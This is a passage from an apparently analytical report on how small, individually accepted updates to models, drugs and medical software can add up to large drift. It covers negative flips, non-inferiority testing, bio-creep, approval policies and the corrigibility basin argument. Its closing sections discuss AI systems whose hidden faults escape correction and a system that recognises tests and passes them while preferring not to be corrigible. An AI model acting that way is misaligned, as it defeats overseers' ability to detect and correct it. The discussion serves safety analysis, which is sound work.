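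The proof covers only a very small language, but it casts doubt on the idea that evaluators can always use one distance to resolve disagreements between those using others. Two evaluators using different sound distances could disagree about which of two updates is larger. Adding test inputs would not always make the comparison stricter either, because a component that takes other components as inputs is checked only on pairs of inputs that count as close, and stricter tests leave fewer such pairs.

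## Comparisons that are transitive but cover only part of the behaviour

Distances between whole programs are hard to define and often uninformative, so developers usually compare versions by something they can measure, such as a score or the answers to a list of questions. Let m(v) be the result for version v. For any m, "m(v) equals m(w)" is an equivalence relation because equality is one. If the results are numbers, "m(w) is at least m(v)" is a preorder. Both relations are therefore transitive, but neither limits changes in behaviour that m doesn't measure.

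### Fixed test sets and minimum scores

Exact agreement on a fixed test of 500 questions does not constrain the answers to any other questions. A single update could change all of those other answers and still pass, so this drift doesn't require a long chain of updates.

If the evaluator changes the test between updates, the guarantee covers only the questions that every test included. An evaluator who replaces the 50 oldest questions before each new update has none of the first test's questions left by the eleventh test. Even if every comparison found exact agreement, v0 and v11 could still disagree on every question.

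A rule that accepts a new version only if its score is at least as high as the previous version's prevents the score from falling, but it doesn't limit how far the score can rise. If the score is the refusal rate on harmful requests, the rule would have stopped the earlier chain that fell from 98% to 78%. It would also accept a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones.

### Watching some outputs and ignoring others

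Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, study rules of this kind for models that give a probability to each of several possible outputs. A copy, in their sense, is a model with a different learning algorithm or different training data from the original, so a retrained version counts as one. In one of their examples, diagnostic software gives probabilities for five levels of hepatitis: absent, minor, moderate, major and extreme. A hospital may care mainly about the last three. If we call these the watched outputs, the four relations for a given patient are:

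- **Justifiably trustworthy:** the copy gives every output the same probability as the original.
- **Equally trustworthy:** the copy gives each watched output the same probability.
- **Almost trustworthy:** the copy gives each watched output the same or a higher probability.
- **Weakly trustworthy:** the copy is almost trustworthy, and both models give non-zero probability to exactly the same outputs.

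All four comparisons are transitive because "equal to" and "at least" are transitive relations. If the watched outputs change from one comparison to the next, the conclusion covers only the outputs watched in both, as with the changing test sets.

Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two chains of copies can start from identical originals, pass the "almost trustworthy" comparison at every link and still differ at every later step. This is possible whenever the originals give some probability to an unwatched output. Suppose the originals have one watched output with probability 0.6 and one unwatched output with probability 0.4. Each copy in chain A moves half of the remaining unwatched probability to the watched output, while each copy in chain B moves a third.

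| Copies made | Unwatched output, chain A | Unwatched output, chain B | Watched output, chain A | Watched output, chain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.800 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.950 | 0.881 |

After i copies, the unwatched output has probability 0.4 × (1/2)ⁱ in chain A and 0.4 × (2/3)ⁱ in chain B, so the two chains differ from the first copy onward. Every link still passes because the watched probability only rises. The copies are also weakly trustworthy, since neither chain's probability for the unwatched output ever reaches zero.

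In this construction, the gap between the chains peaks at about 0.078 after two copies, then shrinks towards zero as both chains approach certainty in the watched output, so the theorem does not show that the chains keep moving apart. The rule also allows chain B to stay unchanged, in which case the gap approaches 0.4.

The distance from v0 can't exceed 0.4, because the watched probability never falls, so only the unwatched 0.4 can move. More generally, if v0 gives the unwatched outputs a total probability of u for some input, every later version stays within total variation distance u of v0 on that input, however long the chain is. This bound is tighter than nε when u is small. If the evaluator watches every output, u is zero and the "almost trustworthy" relation becomes exact equality, since no probability can rise unless another falls.

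Even equal trustworthiness permits similar chains if at least two unwatched outputs have non-zero probability. Updates to the hepatitis software could gradually shift probability from "minor" to "absent" without changing any watched figure. These results show what the rules permit, but not how likely retraining is to produce it. They also assume the probabilities are known exactly, while an evaluator has only estimates with sampling error.

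### Equal accuracy and changed answers

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, also hides changes. Suppose two classifiers (models that choose one answer from a fixed list) answer the same 100 questions. If one is wrong only on questions 1 to 10 and the other only on questions 11 to 20, both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 20 questions.

Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the resulting bound, which is that their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. The bound applies to any two versions in a chain because all versions are compared with the same correct answers. If every version is at least 90% accurate on a 100-question test, v0 and vn disagree on at most 20% of the questions. But ten such versions could still get every question wrong between them,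 if each failed on a different ten. If both models have error rates of 50% or more, the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines predictive churn as the share of examples on which two successively trained models give different predictions. It notes that an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% can produce churn between 1% and 19%. Churn can occur even if the training data stay the same, because training usually involves randomness. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), churn that brings no gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt software built around the earlier model.

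A negative flip is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so large numbers of flips can cancel out. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reducing negative flips in image classifiers, cites earlier work that found negative flips on 4–5% of images between models with identical error rates. In that field, a one-point improvement in accuracy counted as significant.

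"No negative flips" is a transitive relation. If v1 is right wherever v0 is, and v2 is right wherever v1 is, then v2 keeps all of v0's correct answers. This is much stricter than requiring accuracy not to fall, and developers who can't achieve it may instead limit the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines this rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all inputs. With this definition, the rate for the whole chain is at most the sum of the rates for the individual updates, because every answer lost between v0 and vn must have flipped from right to wrong at some update.

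Other researchers divide the number of lost correct answers by the number of questions the old model got right. The sum of the losses from each update is then no longer an upper bound on the overall loss. Suppose v0 answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, v1 answers all 100 correctly, and v2 fails on exactly the 10 that v0 answered correctly. The first update loses none of the earlier correct answers and the second loses 10%, but the loss from v0 to v2 is 100%.

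### Negative flips in language-model updates

Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flip rates above 60% for some language-model updates, with more flips when the overall improvement was small. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips for six updates of openly available models. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the flips. Four of the results show how little the change in accuracy reveals about these flips. The last column uses only questions the old model answered correctly.

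| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

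The test of the Llama update had 3,000 questions. The update lost 277 correct answers, about 9%, and the small change in accuracy implies that it gained roughly 260. So at least about 18% of the answers changed, while the score moved by less than one point. The true share may be higher because this count leaves out questions that both versions got wrong in different ways.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On the multiple-choice tests, flips were concentrated among questions where the old model had low confidence. This pattern was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for programming, so uncertainty in the old model doesn't explain all the flips. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu did not test any with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the flip rates may not carry over to the largest current models.

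The rate of negative flips also depends on the direction of the change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments Llama 3 had made correctly, while moving back lost 21.8% of those Llama 3.1 had made correctly. If both figures refer to the same set of judgments, Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct ones than Llama 3. Operators have a reason to move back because older models often become cheaper after a new release. A second prompt for the same task produced much higher loss rates for nearly all model families, so the ranking of updates by stability may also depend on how the evaluator words the task.

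### Formal equivalence checking

Formal verification replaces the list of test questions with a proof about every input in a chosen region. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines several relations that a tool could try to prove. Strict equivalence requires equal outputs on every input. Argmax equivalence requires only the same top answer, and top-k equivalence requires the same first k answers in the same order. These three relations are transitive, but closeness within ε on every input is a tolerance relation, so it need not be.

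Two models can give the same top answer on every input and still differ in the rest of their output. A network's confidence in its answer could fall from 99% to 51% over a chain of argmax-equivalent updates, and software that acts on the confidence score could then behave differently. Closeness within ε, by contrast, can miss a change in the top answer. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are very close, but their top answers differ.

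It is also often impossible to prove that two networks agree everywhere, because they disagree on some inputs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study networks after pruning, which removes some connections to make a network faster. They point out that pruning always changes some behaviour, so the old and new networks rarely give the same top answer throughout a large region of inputs. They therefore propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the new network to give the same top answer only where the old one has a confidence of at least δ.

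This relation is not transitive. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that v0 gives answer A a probability of 0.95 on some input, v1 gives it 0.6 and v2 gives it 0.1. The update to v1 passes because A is still the top answer. The update to v2 passes because v1 was not confident enough for the rule to apply. But comparing v0 directly with v2 fails, because v0 was confident in A and v2 has a different top answer. Also requiring the new network's confidence to be at least δ would restore transitivity. However, Teuber and colleagues' method benefits from a stricter condition on the old network than on the new one, and the added requirement would remove that difference.

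Their tool, VeryDiff, works on the two networks together:

1. It starts with a region of inputs and a difference of zero, since both networks receive the same input.
2. Layer by layer, it computes bounds on the values in each network and on the difference between them.
3. If the final bounds establish the required relation, the proof covers every input in the region. Otherwise, the tool splits the region in half and tries again.

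Tracking the difference between two networks directly helps because similar networks may each have a wide range of possible outputs yet stay close to each other on any one input. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, VeryDiff proved closeness within ε in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the figures were 352 and 175, though these proofs covered only limited changes to particular images. For networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved δ-Top-1 equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18.

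All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. The 2022 method could not handle even standard digit-recognition networks. Faster tools can now handle them, but Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete for networks built from a common type of unit, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Researchers had already shown the same for closeness within ε.

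Much larger models can be verified if their parameters stay the same. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) presents Scalify, a tool that checks whether splitting a model's calculations across processors preserves the result. Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks. These methods can support exact, transitive claims about a chain of rewrites, much as verified compilers do. They don't apply to retraining or fine-tuning, which change the parameters.

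## Repeated approval against the last accepted version

Developers who retrain or fine-tune a model can rarely prove that its behaviour has stayed the same, so they compare samples of replies from the old and new versions. If each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, the model can get much worse through a series of changes too small for the test to detect. Medical statisticians have worried about the same pattern in drug trials since at least 2003.

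### No loss found, or a small loss shown

A common rule rejects a new version only if it scores significantly worse than the old one. In a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator assumes the new version is no worse and abandons that assumption only if chance would produce a loss at least as large as the one observed no more than 5% of the time.

Passing this test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the evaluator runs each version on 1,000 independent prompts, and an update lowers the true success rate from 90% to 89%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test flags a loss only when the observed score drops by at least 2.3 points or so, which happens about 18% of the time. After ten such updates the true rate is 80%. A direct comparison with the original would almost always flag this ten-point loss, because it is more than six standard errors.

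With fresh samples for every comparison, the test has roughly a four in five chance of flagging at least one of the ten updates. But a flag stops only one update, and a developer who resubmits the same model for a new test will probably succeed. Getting all ten updates accepted takes about twelve submissions on average.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that still counts as "not worse", and assumes the new version is worse by at least that much. The new version passes only if the data rule this out. An equivalence test does the same in both directions, so a version that is better by more than the margin also fails. Small samples now make passing harder. With a margin of two percentage points and 1,000 prompts per version, a new version passes a non-inferiority test only about 44% of the time when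 both versions have a true success rate of 90%.

Neither kind of result is transitive. Suppose v0, v1 and v2 succeed on 900, 885 and 870 of their 1,000 prompts, and the margin is five percentage points.

| Comparison | Observed loss | Significant loss? | Largest loss consistent with the data | Shown to be within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 to v1 | 1.5 points | No | 3.8 points | Yes |
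| v1 to v2 | 1.5 points | No | 3.9 points | Yes |
| v0 to v2 | 3.0 points | Yes | 5.3 points | No |

Testing on more prompts helps with only one of these rules. With unlimited prompts, "no significant loss" would become "no loss at all", which is transitive, but "shown to be within five points" would become "at most five points worse", which is not.

Drug companies face this problem when they change how they make a medicine. Two formulations are bioequivalent if they deliver similar amounts of the active ingredient into the body, which usually means that the ratio of their averages must lie between 80% and 125%. *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) examines what a chain of such results implies about the first and last formulations. If the true differences are small or zero, one can be fairly confident that these two are bioequivalent after two or three steps, but not after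 six. In the worst case, with all six steps at the lower limit, the last formulation would deliver 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the amount the first did.

The same work finds that transitivity decreases as the individual studies become more powerful, because a powerful study can confirm that a formulation is within the limits even when it is close to the edge. Similarly, with model versions, more data make each test result more reliable but also let larger real losses pass. With a five-point margin, a model whose true success rate has fallen from 90% to 86% passes a non-inferiority test about 17% of the time with 1,000 prompts per version, and about 92% of the time with 20,000.

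Two generic medicines can also differ from each other even when each matches the same original. *Dissolution Studies of Generic Medications* compared how products sold in Argentina dissolve in the laboratory and found that transitivity did not hold in general. The same can happen with two model versions that branch from one original.

### Errors that build up over repeated tests

Repeating a significance test makes false alarms more likely. If twenty updates change nothing, testing each at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one. The evaluator can hold the overall false-alarm rate to 5% by testing each update at 0.25%, but the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89% then drops from 18% to about 2%.

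Repeated non-inferiority testing can lead to false approvals. A model that is worse by exactly the margin passes a 5% test one time in twenty. A developer who submits twenty such models therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

Poor testing can also favour approval. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial that cannot distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well show that it is "not worse". *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment and the analysis still counts them in their original groups, the chance of a false non-inferiority result can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. A software fault that sent some of the new model's test prompts to the old model would have a similar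 effect.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

When an effective treatment exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. They may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is safer or easier to take. That drug can then become the comparator in the next trial. Bio-creep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can result when each drug in a series is approved as non-inferior to the one approved before it.

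Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, trace the concern to D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*. Later studies also cite Fleming (2008), who in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* considers these trials reliable when the existing treatment has a substantial effect, and the estimate of that effect is precise and still applies to the new trial. All three conditions become harder to meet along a chain, because later comparators may be weaker and researchers know their effects only through earlier comparisons.

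*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of eleven trials to find out how often bio-creep might occur. The first trial in each series compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten compared new drugs with approved ones. A new drug passed only if its trial showed that it kept more than half of the comparator's estimated benefit over placebo. In the main simulations, the next comparator was always the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit. The study ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings.

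Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Drugs with almost no advantage over placebo were approved in at most 6% of series, and drugs worse than placebo in at most 1%. In the largest trials, both figures were 1% or lower.

The approval rule partly explains these low rates. It estimates the new drug's benefit over placebo by adding the drug's measured difference from the comparator to the comparator's own estimated benefit. It also adds the variances of the two estimates, so the test accounts for uncertainty from earlier trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson give the example of a lung cancer trial that compared pemetrexed with docetaxel. Because an earlier trial had estimated docetaxel's benefit only roughly, pemetrexed would have had to look slightly better than docetaxel to count as non-inferior under their rule.

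Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of drug trials in which the drugs became less effective over time, because the share of patients who could benefit from them fell from 95% to 45%. When they left out the uncertainty about the comparator, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series. When they included it, the rate was up to 16.3%. Larger trials reduced the highest rate only to 10.2%, because they measured a changing effect more precisely without correcting for the change.

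In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs didn't depend on the current standard. In one variation, new drugs were on average slightly worse than the drug they would replace, as if manufacturers had modified it and lost a little of its effect. For one setting, this raised the share of series that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%, even with the correct treatment of uncertainty. Bio-creep therefore depends heavily on where candidates come from. This variation resembles a chain of model updates more closely than the other simulations do, because each version of a model usually comes from the one before.

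Gladstone and Vach looked at the margins in 174 real non-inferiority trials. For each trial, they simulated the probability that a treatment declared non-inferior was actually worse than the existing one, and the median was 56%. That figure assumes that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse. If only half are worse, the average probability falls to 36%. Both figures count any inferiority, however slight, and apply to single trials, so they don't measure how far a chain of treatments has declined.

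Some fields of medicine do have such chains. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns of bio-creep when researchers test new generations of stents or heart valves only against previous generations. For drugs that prevent migraine, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, which helps stop the standard from falling with each new drug.

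### Acceptable updates to medical software

Manufacturers can update software far more often than drugs. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical machine-learning software update it under a protocol agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies which statistical rules such a protocol could use and whether they would prevent bio-creep.

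They begin by defining which updates are acceptable. Medical classifiers usually have at least two measures of performance: sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. Their acceptability graph has a point for every possible model and an arrow from f to g if g is an acceptable update to f. Let mₖ(f) be the score of f on measure k, and let εₖ be the margin for that measure. There is an arrow from f to g if

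- mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and
- mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one measure k.

An update may therefore lose a little on one measure if it gains on another. But two acceptable updates can together make a model worse on both. With a margin of 0.05, consider these three models:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| g | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| h | 0.77 | 0.77 |

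The graph has an arrow from f to g because specificity improves, and one from g to h because sensitivity improves. It has no arrow from f to h because neither of h's scores is higher than f's, although both are within the margin. The second update recovers only part of the sensitivity lost in the first, and loses all the specificity gained. Transitivity can therefore fail even when the accumulated loss is within the margin. If the margins are zero, the relation becomes "no worse on any measure and better on at least one", which is transitive.

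### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. At each point in time, the manufacturer proposes a new model, and the policy determines whether it replaces the current one.

- **Fixed** keeps the original model and approves no updates.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each proposal against the last approved model at the 5% level. This is a neighbour comparison.
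- **Baseline** tests each proposal against the original model at the 5% level. This is an anchored comparison.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) tests each proposal against all previously approved models and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) also tests against earlier approved models, but allows more errors when the software has clearly improved.

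An approval is bad if the new model is an unacceptable update to at least one previously approved model. This definition covers both gradual decline and the errors from running many tests.

Under BAC, the manufacturer compares a proposal with the approved models in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal is approved only if it passes every comparison, including the first one it should fail. The chance of passing that one is at most the error level of the test, so a longer list of earlier models doesn't raise the chance of approving a given bad proposal.

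Errors can still build up across proposals, so BAC also has an error budget. In the simulations, the budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of about fifteen time points. Each proposal uses some of the budget, which becomes available again once the proposal's test has left the window. If all proposals get equal shares, each is tested at an error level of a little over 1%.

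This limit applies to each window separately, so it allows up to about 2.6 expected bad approvals over 200 time points. A window covering the whole history would give a stronger guarantee, but the manufacturer would never recover any of the budget, and later improvements would have little chance of approval.

BABR adds to the budget whenever an approved model is shown to be superior to the latest benchmark and replaces it. Feng and colleagues chose not to add to it for approval alone, because a manufacturer could alternate between two models that are acceptable updates to each other and keep gaining approvals without improving.

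### What happened in the simulations

The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. The margin was 0.05 for both measures. Each proposal was worse than the current model by half the margin (0.025) on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin (0.0125) on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two approved updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. There were 200 time points, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

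In the second simulation, the proposed updates improved for the first fifteen time points, then alternately declined and improved for ten time points each. This is more realistic because a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad updates. The preprint's final scores follow, with specificity first and sensitivity second.

| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
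| Fixed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 0.712 / 0.711 |
| Reset | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.782 / 0.777 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

The published version, *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), describes the same simulations and reaches the same conclusions. It graphs the scores and puts the tables in a supplement, so the exact figures here come from the preprint.

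In the steady decline, Reset approved fewer than nine updates on average, yet both measures fell by about seven points. That exceeds the five-point margin, so the final model would have failed a direct comparison based on its true performance. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost around one point.

Baseline did much worse in the second simulation. Comparing each update with v0 limits how far performance can fall below v0 but doesn't protect later gains. Once the software had improved well beyond v0, later models could lose much of that improvement and still compare well with v0. Baseline approved more than 42 updates on average, and performance rose and fell almost as it did under Blind. Reset did protect later gains in this simulation, and it scored slightly higher than BAC and BABR because its 5% tests made it easier for good updates to pass.

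These results show what each policy permits, but they don't estimate how often real software would decline. The first simulation assumes a long run of proposals designed to exploit the margin. Feng and colleagues argue that something similar could happen without bad intent, for example if a manufacturer repeatedly simplified a model to make it cheaper, or kept fitting it too closely to its training data.

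### The cost of stricter approval

To measure how much delay reduced performance, Feng and colleagues averaged the approved model's performance over time. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained a simple model as patient data accumulated. All the policies that allowed updates ended with scores of about 0.95 on both measures, but some reached that level sooner. Average sensitivity was 0.922 under Blind, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under BAC and BABR. If a policy missed a small improvement, the manufacturer eventually proposed a larger one that was easier to detect.

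In another simulation, each proposal was better than the last approved model by a fixed four points, which removed this chance to catch up. Average specificity was 0.790 under Blind, 0.770 under Reset, 0.757 under BABR and 0.753 under BAC. BABR did slightly better than BAC because the rapid improvements added to its error budget. Both versions of the paper state that the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4%, but the preprint's table gives 0.802 for both. By those figures, BABR was slower than Reset but ended at the same level.

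Feng and colleagues conclude that none of the fully automatic policies they studied can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

### Changing populations

BAC and BABR use past data to predict how models will compare in future. If the patient population changes but the same updates remain acceptable, the policies can still work. In a simulation of this case, BAC had the same error rate as with an unchanging population.

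The policies failed when the ranking of the models kept changing. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them while they looked better, and the final model had a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the original model at the same time. Averaged over the period, the gap was smaller, at 0.687 against 0.711. BABR gave similar results. A bad approval is also hard to define in this setting, because an update that looks harmful one month may be the better model the next. In the published version, they recommend tracking the scores of all proposed models and using these policies only while the models' order is reasonably stable.

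*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees require independent data from a single unchanging distribution, and looks for approval policies that can control errors as the distribution shifts. Feng adds in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* that the distribution is unlikely to stay fixed in practice.

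The FDA also describes research into reusing one benchmark dataset to test many updates, since collecting new data for every small change may be impractical. In the published study, Feng and colleagues allowed only data collected after the manufacturer proposed an update, because the manufacturer could have trained the model on older data. Machine-learning competitions already use methods that protect a shared test set when competitors adapt to earlier results. But these methods can't evaluate an update that uses patient information missing from the original dataset, such as a newly measured biomarker.

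## How drift grows over many updates

The bound nε assumes that each update adds its own error and leaves earlier drift unchanged, but many updates change it. Including some of the original training data in every update removes part of the existing drift each time. If a model instead generates the training data for its successor, the successor may copy and exaggerate the model's mistakes.

### A recurrence for drift

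Let d(n) be the distance between v0 and vn, and suppose the developer makes each version by applying a procedure U to the one before. Two numbers describe U:

- ε limits how far U moves the original model, so d(v0, U(v0)) ≤ ε.
- c is the factor by which U can shrink or enlarge the distance between two models, so d(U(v), U(w)) ≤ c · d(v, w).

The second number is the sensitivity of the update procedure, in the same sense as the sensitivity of a function in Fuzz. Going from v0 to the next version by way of U(v0), the triangle inequality gives

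d(n+1) ≤ d(U(vn), U(v0)) + d(U(v0), v0) ≤ c · d(n) + ε.

Since d(0) = 0, applying this n times gives

d(n) ≤ ε(1 + c + c² + ... + cⁿ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets is n if c = 1, and (cⁿ − 1)/(c − 1) otherwise. The table uses ε = 0.01 and total variation distance.

| Updates | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
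| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 (the maximum) |

If c is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − c), which is 0.10 here. If c is 1.1, the bound reaches the maximum at the 26th update.

If every version is within 0.01 of its predecessor, the drift after twenty updates is at most 0.20. This rules out the 0.57 in the last column, where c = 1.1 and the twentieth update alone can move the model by about 0.06. But a fixed tolerance between successive versions doesn't guarantee that drift stays as low as in the first column, because it doesn't require updates to undo earlier drift.

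### Errors that cancel and budgets that shrink

Drift reaches the worst-case bound of nε only if every error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the typical drift after n updates is √n times the typical error of one. Suppose each update changes a model's refusal rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The typical drift is then about 4.5 points after 20 updates and 10 points after 100. If every update instead moved the rate one point in the same direction, the drift would be 20 points and 100 points.

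If updates tend to change behaviour in the same direction, even slightly, the total change eventually exceeds the random drift. Suppose each update also lowers the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 points. After twenty updates the systematic loss is 4 points, slightly less than the random drift. After a hundred it is 20 points, twice the random drift. An evaluator checking one update at a time would have trouble noticing a 0.2-point loss among random changes of about one point.

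Developers can also limit drift by tightening the tolerance as the chain gets longer. If the first update may move the model by at most 0.01, and each later update by at most half as much as the one before, the total stays below 0.02 for any number of updates. However, sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies, so each update needs four times as many replies to check as the one before, and the eleventh needs about a million times as many as the first.

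A tolerance of ε/n² for the nth update falls more slowly and still has a finite total, about 1.64ε. Testing the eleventh update then takes about 15,000 times as many replies as testing the first. A tolerance of ε/n is too loose because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, although it is only about 3.6 after twenty terms. Any budget with a finite total eventually allows only tiny changes, which defeats the purpose of updating a model.

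### Corrigible agents and the basin argument

When AI systems help to design their successors, c depends partly on those systems' goals. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argues that c could be below 1 for a corrigible agent, which he defines as one that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

His argument starts from the observation that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will tend to pass the distortion on, and later agents may add their own. But a corrigible agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences rather than its own. It can want this even if it is wrong about some of the overseer's preferences, because with even a rough model of the overseer it can predict that the overseer would want that model improved.

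Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start close enough to it become more corrigible over time. He compares such a chain of agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He also expects corrigibility to limit the value drift that could occur as developers combine AI systems into more powerful ones, unless the drift becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility.

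In this argument, the model's distance from what the overseer wants shrinks. A corrigible chain could therefore move far from v0 if v0 matched the overseer's preferences poorly.

The recurrence gives a condition for staying in the basin. Suppose c is below 1 only within a distance r of the target. If an agent is at the edge of the basin, its successor is at most c · r + ε from the target, which is still within r if ε ≤ (1 − c)r. With c = 0.9 and r = 0.2, a chain that starts in the basin stays there if each step adds an error of at most 0.02. With errors of 0.03 per step, a chain can leave the basin even though no single error is large.

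Christiano calls his account a simplification and "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the ravine, so developers would have to build agents whose likely successors stay inside. He also excludes agents that cooperate only because they share the overseer's long-term goals, since a slight difference in goals could turn agent and overseer into adversaries. An agent that learns corrigibility through training may also fail to be corrigible in situations unlike those it trained on.

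Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, bases his objection on that last problem. Engineers improve a design by finding faults, understanding them and fixing them. He expects this process to remove all the detectable faults in a corrigible system quickly and then "run out of fuel", leaving the faults that appear only in new conditions. He compares the engineers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI system might face its equivalent of the storm after it has helped to run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

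In terms of the recurrence, Gillen's objection is that c may be below 1 only for errors that somebody can see. If each update adds 0.01 of visible error and 0.01 of hidden error, and corrections remove a tenth of the visible error each time, the visible error never exceeds 0.10. The hidden error can reach 0.20 after twenty updates and keeps growing.

One reply is to make the changes in small steps and look for problems at each one. Gillen doubts this would help much. A system that came to prefer not to be corrigible might be capable enough by then to recognise a test and pass it. Training against a bad behaviour may also remove the behaviour but leave its cause, so the developer loses evidence of the problem. He agrees that each fix improves the odds a little, but thinks the benefit soon stops growing. He concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail, based on his own rough estimates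 of how many hidden faults are plausible, which he says are hard to make without bias.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) tries to formalise part of the argument. It presents a method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts changes through designated channels, without loss of performance. An agent with such a goal would have one less reason to resist correction. People would still have to notice what needed correcting, and Gillen expects that step to fail.

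### Small errors in agents that modify themselves

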